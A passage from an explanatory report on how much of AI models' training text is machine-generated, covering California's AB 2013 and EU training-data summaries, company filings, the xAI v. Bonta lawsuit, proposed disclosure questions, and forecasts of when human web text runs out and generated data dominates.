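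The notice doesn't mention rephrasing, so a developer might also claim that rephrasing a web page merely enriches it. That reading seems strained, because enrichment in the Commission's examples adds descriptions to data, while rephrasing replaces the text itself. The table gives a plausible reading of both laws for several kinds of training text.

| Training text | Synthetic under AB 2013? | Reported in EU section 2.5? |
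|---|---|---|
| Web pages the developer had a model rephrase | Yes, with the pages as seed data | Probably |
| The same corpus, downloaded ready-made | Unclear, since someone else generated it | No, it belongs with public datasets |
| Web pages from which a model removed menus | Probably not, as cleaning is a separate topic | No |
| Textbook chapters written from topic titles | Depends on what counts as seed data | Yes |
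| Another model's reasoning traces | Depends on what counts as seed data | Yes, as distillation |
| The model's own RL attempts, scored by a program | Depends on what counts as seed data | Probably not, since there is no other model |
| AI-written pages in a web crawl | Probably not | No, they belong with crawled data |

The RL row could leave out a lot of text. Olmo 3 was trained on more than 7 billion tokens of its own attempts. The attempts that Qwen3 32B scored would probably be reported under AI feedback, but those that a program checked might not appear anywhere on the form.

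In California, the unclear cases hardly matter in practice because developers only have to say whether they used synthetic data generation at all, so a company that rephrased one page would answer "yes", just like one that generated its whole corpus.

The size figures don't reveal the share of model-written text either. On the EU form, each developer ticks one of three ranges for all its text combined: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so a model trained once through SYNTH's 80 billion tokens would be in the same range as Olmo 3, with its 5.8 trillion. Yet models wrote nearly all of SYNTH and only about 2% of Olmo 3's tokens before post-training.

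Reporting generated text in the same ranges wouldn't solve this. If a developer reported more than 10 trillion tokens in total and between 1 billion and 10 trillion generated tokens, the generated share could be less than 0.01% or almost 100%. AB 2013 also allows "general ranges" but doesn't define them.

### What the companies have filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It addresses the twelfth topic in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." OpenAI gives the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video.

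OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers ambiguously to information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The California statement uses nearly the same phrase but lists synthetic data separately, so the phrase probably refers to what people write.

Anthropic's California statement is longer but no more precise about amounts. The law firm Goodwin compared the two statements in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Both named synthetic data only as a general category, along with public data, data from partners, and data from users or human evaluators.

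Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that Anthropic put the size of its training data at "billions of tokens". Johnston thinks this is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. Compared with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, "billions" is at best a very loose description. Johnston also ran Anthropic's statement through the Pangram detector, which classified all of it as AI-written.

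xAI's California statement names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Johnston considers it about as vague as the other two.

The EU form produces somewhat more information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model went on the EU market. The table gives the summary's answers on synthetic data.

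| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Total text | More than 10 trillion tokens, including synthetic data and human-generated text |
| AI-generated data created for training | Yes |
| Kinds of data | Text, image, video and audio |
| General-purpose models that generated them | OpenAI's own, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
| Other models that generated them | Specialized internal and third-party models |
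| What the other models were for | Filling gaps where data are scarce, with examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes |
| Additional comments | None |

The list of generators is the most informative answer because it confirms that OpenAI trains new models on text from its older ones, which outsiders could previously only infer. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model, so it presumably did not start from GPT-5.6's parameters. In the owl experiments, hidden preferences rarely passed between models with different starting points. If the same is true here, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to have picked up habits visible in the older models' text than hidden ones.

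The list may not be complete, since OpenAI uses the word "including". It doesn't name the third-party models or link to the older models' summaries. The section on user data could also cover some model-generated text. OpenAI says it may train on interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and reports these as user data. They contain the model's replies as well as the user's messages, and the form doesn't separate the two.

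For human-written data, OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. It again gives no amount, so we can't tell whether these examples are a large part of post-training or a few thousand documents.

Comparing summaries over time doesn't reveal a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text data in the same words as the GPT-6 Astra summary, apart from the model's name, and gives the same size range. The generated share could have doubled between the two models without any change to the description. The only hint of a trend is on a voluntary help page, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which says the company "increasingly" uses synthetic data.

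### How many summaries exist, and how good they are

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for EU summaries and grades them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five as of January 12, 2026, and the major developers had not yet published any. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the disclosure rule on August 2, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

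Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the team had found 39 summaries and graded 38. The Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries, with 64 graded and 16 awaiting grades. The Lab could not find summaries for 46 models.

The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one barely changed, from 39 of 59 (66%) in August to 80 of 126 (63%) in the later count. The second figure may be lower partly because the Lab had decided to treat closely related models as separate. For example, it found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Chinese developers, the Lab had found a summary only from MiniMax in August, but the later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

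The Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency, which covers how clear and complete it is, and another for usefulness to people such as copyright owners. These are some results from the later count.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
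| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

These grades are a poor guide to how much we know about a model's generated share. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 has the worst grades in the table, yet the company's voluntary technical report gives one of the clearest figures for that share of any model. Only 28 of the 242 metrics in the framework by Blankvoort and colleagues concern synthetic data, and those 28 also cover the form's section for miscellaneous sources. In August the Lab found ambiguous wording about synthetic data despite the form's explicit fields for it, but even a summary that answered every field perfectly could leave out the generated share.

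### xAI v. Bonta

California's law may not survive in its present form. On December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company argued that the law would destroy trade secrets and force it to speak against its will.

The trade-secret argument is that a dataset can be valuable because competitors don't know about it. In its request for an injunction, xAI said that the sources and sizes of its datasets, the types of data and their purposes were all secrets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. On this argument, making the company publish them would amount to the government taking its property. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law has no exemption for trade secrets.

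On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the property claim too abstract, because xAI had to show that the specific information it would disclose was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

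The outcome of xAI's free speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Under the test he applied, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but the company had not shown that it was likely to.

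Bernal also rejected the claim that "high-level summary" is too vague, since a list of required topics follows the phrase. He did not decide whether data used in "development" differ from data used in "training". For synthetic data, the difference could be large, because a developer may generate text for trial models that it never releases.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants the strictest test, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The state replied that factual information about a product is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about products.

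The ruling could affect other AI laws. A Supreme Court doctrine called Zauderer lets governments require some factual disclosures without meeting a demanding test. Bernal didn't rely on the doctrine, but xAI wants courts to limit it to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this limit would also call into question two other AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

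The court heard the appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled as of November 28. The case in the lower court is on hold, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case continues.

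xAI's trade-secret argument is stronger for a list of sources than for a yes-or-no answer on synthetic data. Elon Musk had already announced that the company would train on Grok's rewrites. The exact share, or the method of rewriting, could still be a valuable secret.

Swift's *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (2026) reports that supporters of AB 2013 compare the summaries it requires to ingredient labels, while xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola. American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to list their data sources in order of size.

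### Questions that would make the share trackable

Four questions would be enough to follow the human-written share from one model to the next:

1. How many tokens did the model train on in each stage, counting repeats?
2. In each stage, what percentage of those tokens got their wording from people, from a model rewriting a source text, from a model writing without one, and from ordinary programs? What percentage is of unknown origin?
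3. Which models generated the text, and roughly how much did each contribute?
4. In RL, how many tokens did the model generate, how many did it train on, and what scored the attempts?

The law would also need a definition of model-written text that doesn't depend on what a developer calls the process. It could count a document as model-written if a model chose most of its words. That would include pages a model rephrased but not pages from which it only removed menus.

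It would be enough for developers to report percentages in ranges of ten points. By the estimates from NVIDIA's documents, the figures for Nemotron 3 Super would be 30–40% for text that models rewrote and 10–20% for text they wrote without a source. For Olmo 3, each would be 0–10% before post-training. The present EU form would put Nemotron 3 Super under "more than 10 trillion tokens" and Olmo 3 in the range below, which doesn't show how much their shares of model-generated text differ.

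Most of the record-keeping should take little work. A developer has to set the proportions of its training mixture before training, and it knows which datasets it paid to generate. NVIDIA has already published percentages for 16 categories. Older datasets with poor records would take more work, and someone would have to decide how to classify mixed ones such as code.

Web pages captured since late 2022 are harder to classify, because nobody labeled them as human or AI-written. A developer could report them as unknown or run a detector on a random sample. With 10,000 pages and a true AI share of 24%, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way. At the prices in the DeGenTWeb study, checking 10,000 sites would cost more than $10,000 with Pangram's commercial detector and about $30 with Binoculars. The detectors' errors would be much larger than the sampling error,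 so a law should require developers to name the detector and the cut-off score they used.

The larger drawback is what competitors might learn. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Answering the second question wouldn't reveal any sources, but it could save a rival some expensive experiments like those Kang and colleagues ran to find good mixtures. The answers about generators and RL would probably be even more sensitive, since they suggest how a company trains its models and where it spends its computing budget.

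Publishing ranges or delaying publication would limit this. If developers published the percentages a year after a model's release, competitors would see a mixture the company had probably replaced, and researchers could still follow the trend. Developers could give the AI Office the figures earlier, in confidence. For companies that only adapt an existing model, the EU already limits the summary to the data they added, and the same limit would work here.

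Whether the benefit justifies the burden depends on how the public would use the figure. Bernal noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally too weak a reason to compel speech. Researchers could use the share to study model collapse and the demand for human writing, but Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the share is a weak guide to how a model will behave. For someone worried about a model's values, an answer to the third question, with a short description of what the generators were told to write, would probably be more useful than the percentage.

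## Forecasts of when human text runs out and when generated data dominates

Until developers publish the percentages of human and generated data they train on, forecasters must rely on scattered dataset sizes and rough estimates of how much people have written. They predict two dates that people often confuse. The run-out date is when a single training run uses all the suitable human text on the public web. The dominance date is when generated data make up more than half of a model's training data.

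Human text could run out before or after generated data dominates. A developer could use every usable human page while training on no generated data at all. In practice, dominance is arriving first. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi (no relation to Kimi K2). Their main corpus has 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion (45%) are synthetic. The other 12 trillion equal only 4% of the human text that Epoch AI estimates is available.

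### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

The best-known run-out forecast is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024). It estimates the stock in four steps:

1. Count the pages. Google's index has about 250 billion, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. Convert them to tokens. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers let each number vary over its plausible range, the median was 510 trillion.
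3. Remove poor text. Experiments with filters suggest that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough once duplicates are gone.
4. Allow for repetition. Training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having 3 to 15 times more of it. The researchers capped this at 5, because the higher values would take a wasteful number of passes.

For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or about 306 trillion tokens, of which only 102 trillion are unique. Epoch AI puts the stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

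That range is wide, but it has only a modest effect on the date. Villalobos and colleagues found that training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer.

The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI has also published a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year for language datasets, and its director told Semafor that training data were growing by 200% a year (threefold) and the internet by 7%. Datasets would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years at 2.4-fold growth, 3.1 years at threefold and 2.6 years at 3.7-fold.

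The forecast gives equal weight to a second projection, based on computation. The most efficient use of a budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a budget of C operations therefore calls for

D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. For 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch AI expected in 2028, D is about 400 trillion. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

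Developers often train a smaller model on more data than this formula gives, because a small model is cheaper to run. If they use k times as many tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation uses √k times as much data. With k = 5, the projected run-out date moves earlier, to 2027. With k = 100, which would have maximized profits under some of Epoch AI's assumptions, it moves to 2025. The k = 100 case has evidently not happened, at least among models with published dataset sizes.

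### The 2022 forecast, the 2024 forecast and the datasets of 2026

Epoch AI's earlier forecast was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic because those assumptions excluded major gains in data efficiency, and they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

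The 2022 forecast assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and papers, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

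The 2022 forecast was accurate about how quickly demand for training text would grow, but it underestimated the supply. By April 2024, Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of the total stock.

The 2024 forecast seems to have the opposite problem so far. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two Chinese models. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion for the original Kimi K2 model, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training that model on another 15 trillion, some of them from images and other media. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model focused on Korean, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion for another Korean model.

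| Model | Date | Tokens | Compared with a stock of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5, including K2 | January 2026 | About 30 trillion | 10% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 25 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 3% |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
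| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 trillion | 7% |

Even these percentages overstate how much human text the models used, because the totals include generated text. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus is NVIDIA's Nemotron data. If about half of that is generated, as in the data used to train Nemotron 3 Super, then models generated at least a third of Motif 3's training data.

The largest published datasets were ahead of the 2.4-fold trend in 2025 but well behind it in 2026, when the trend implied 58 trillion tokens. If datasets started growing at the old rate again from 33 trillion tokens, they would use up the stock of human text in about two and a half years, around the beginning of 2029, but if they stay at their present size, they will never use it up.

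The closed companies may be using more. Epoch AI's table of datasets also has one entry that doesn't fit, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This is presumably an estimate, and an unknown share of those tokens would be repeated or generated text.

Growth in training computation gives a date closer to the original forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Epoch AI expected human text to run out. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, training runs would reach that level in 2.9 years, so 2028 is still plausible on this measure. But the formula applies only if developers spend the computation on pretraining. RL now accounts for a large share of the computation for some models and uses hardly any additional human text.

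The interval runs to 2032, so the 2024 forecast could still come true. It would come true when a single training run used about 300 trillion tokens of human text, counting repeats. I expect that to happen late in the interval, if at all.

### What prominent forecasters have said

The business research company Gartner (2023) predicted that 60% of data for AI would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1% in 2021. Nobody has counted all the data used in AI, which includes simulated driving and altered photographs, so the prediction can't be fully tested. But it was clearly wrong for language models. Even Phi-4, released at the end of 2024, was trained on less than 60% synthetic data, and most large models probably used much less.

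Gartner's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022) predicted that synthetic data would "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030. Gartner didn't define a threshold for this, but 90% of the training tokens in most leading models seems reasonable. No large general-purpose model with published data is near that share. Gartner's definition of synthetic data also covers simulations and anonymized records, which makes the prediction easier to fulfil and harder to check.

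Gartner (2026) predicts that half of organizations will adopt "zero-trust" data governance by 2028, which means checking where data came from before relying on it, because they can no longer assume people wrote it. Organizations already can't assume this about the open web. The prediction is about company policy, so it could come true whatever happens to the generated share of training data.

Elon Musk said in January 2025 that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", and that this had happened in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In a longer quotation, he listed "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos" (Nairametrics, 2025). Taken literally, this was false. The largest published text datasets of 2024 were about 3% of the size of the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the world's video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion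 tokens, and AI companies were still buying books in bulk in the summer of 2026. He may have meant that developers had already used most of the good text that was easy to get, which is more plausible.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a machine learning conference that "we have achieved peak data and there'll be no more", according to PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025). The flat totals of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this if "peak data" means that the human text in the largest training runs stops growing. Sutskever also expected a shortage to force developers to change how they build models. They have moved towards generated data and RL, but the shortage may not be the main reason. RL also improved models greatly for relatively little money, and developers might well have adopted it even with unlimited human text.

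In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that data from AI systems' own interactions with the world would eventually far exceed human data in both amount and quality. They gave no date, but said this had already happened in formal mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million.

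For a general-purpose model, the prediction would come true when most of its training tokens came from its own attempts or those of other agents. That still looks some way off. The largest K2-Horizon model first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code and other documents. Its developers added agent transcripts only in mid-training, as one of several kinds of data in about 1.9 trillion tokens. The change could be much closer if measured by computation instead of tokens.

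### When generated text would pass half

A simple model gives a dominance date for a single developer. Suppose it has H tokens of human text, growing by a factor h each year, and G tokens of generated text, growing by a factor g. The two are equal after

t = ln(H / G) / ln(g / h)

years. With 15 trillion human tokens growing 1.3-fold a year and 5 trillion generated tokens doubling every year, t = ln 3 / ln(2 / 1.3), or about 2.6 years. At that point there are about 29 trillion of each.

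| Yearly growth of human text | Yearly growth of generated text | Years until they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 2.6 |
| None | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 7.7 |
| 2.4-fold | 2-fold | Never |

Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters, so the model also works if the total size of the dataset stays fixed and generated text replaces human text. In the main example, the generated share rises from 25% to 34% after one year, 44% after two and 55% after three.

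The starting mixture matters at least as much as the growth rates. At the main example's growth rates, a developer that started with K2-Horizon's 12 trillion human and 10 trillion generated tokens would reach half generated data in five months, while one that started with Olmo 3's mixture would need almost nine years. A single date for when generated data will dominate AI training in general therefore makes little sense.

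Generated data dominates sooner if we measure computation instead of tokens. Suppose the developer in the main example also does RL that takes as much computation in the first year as training on 5 trillion tokens, and that this also doubles every year. If the model trains on a tenth of the tokens it samples, it samples 11.5 trillion in the first year and trains on 1.15 trillion. Measured in tokens, counting those 1.15 trillion as generated data brings the date when it dominates forward from 2.6 to 2.1 years. If we measure computation, RL counts as the full 5 trillion, and the date comes after 11 months. If we also include the computation used to write the generated text, and a model of the same size wrote it, the date comes after seven months.

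### What could keep the human share up

Private writing is the largest remaining source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which could bring the total stock to 3 quadrillion. Demand grows so fast in their model that this would delay the run-out date by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also seriously violate privacy, and no single developer could train on all the data because rival companies control different parts of it.

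Books are easier to get. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, reports that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million books of 80,000 words each contain about 107 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. To change the overall share much, developers would have to buy tens of millions of different titles or repeat the ones they have many times. The purchases make more sense as a way to get long, carefully edited text that the web lacks.

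Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far too expensive for ordinary pretraining text. Expert work can be worth the price in post-training, where a few thousand good examples or well-designed tasks can matter, but it will barely change the human-written share of training tokens.

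Conversations with chatbots supply more text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. If users' messages made up a tenth of the combined text, people were typing about 11 billion words a day, or more than 5 trillion tokens a year. That is a lot of new human writing, although much of it must be short, repetitive or pasted from elsewhere. At that ratio, whole conversations would contain nine model-written words for every human one, so a developer would have to separate out the users' messages to raise the human share of its training data.

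Some of these conversations replace writing that people used to publish. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, that had fallen below 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The article also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors, in which the most skilled and best-regarded were the most likely to leave. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead still writes the question, but only the chatbot's developer can train on it, and no other programmer writes an answer.
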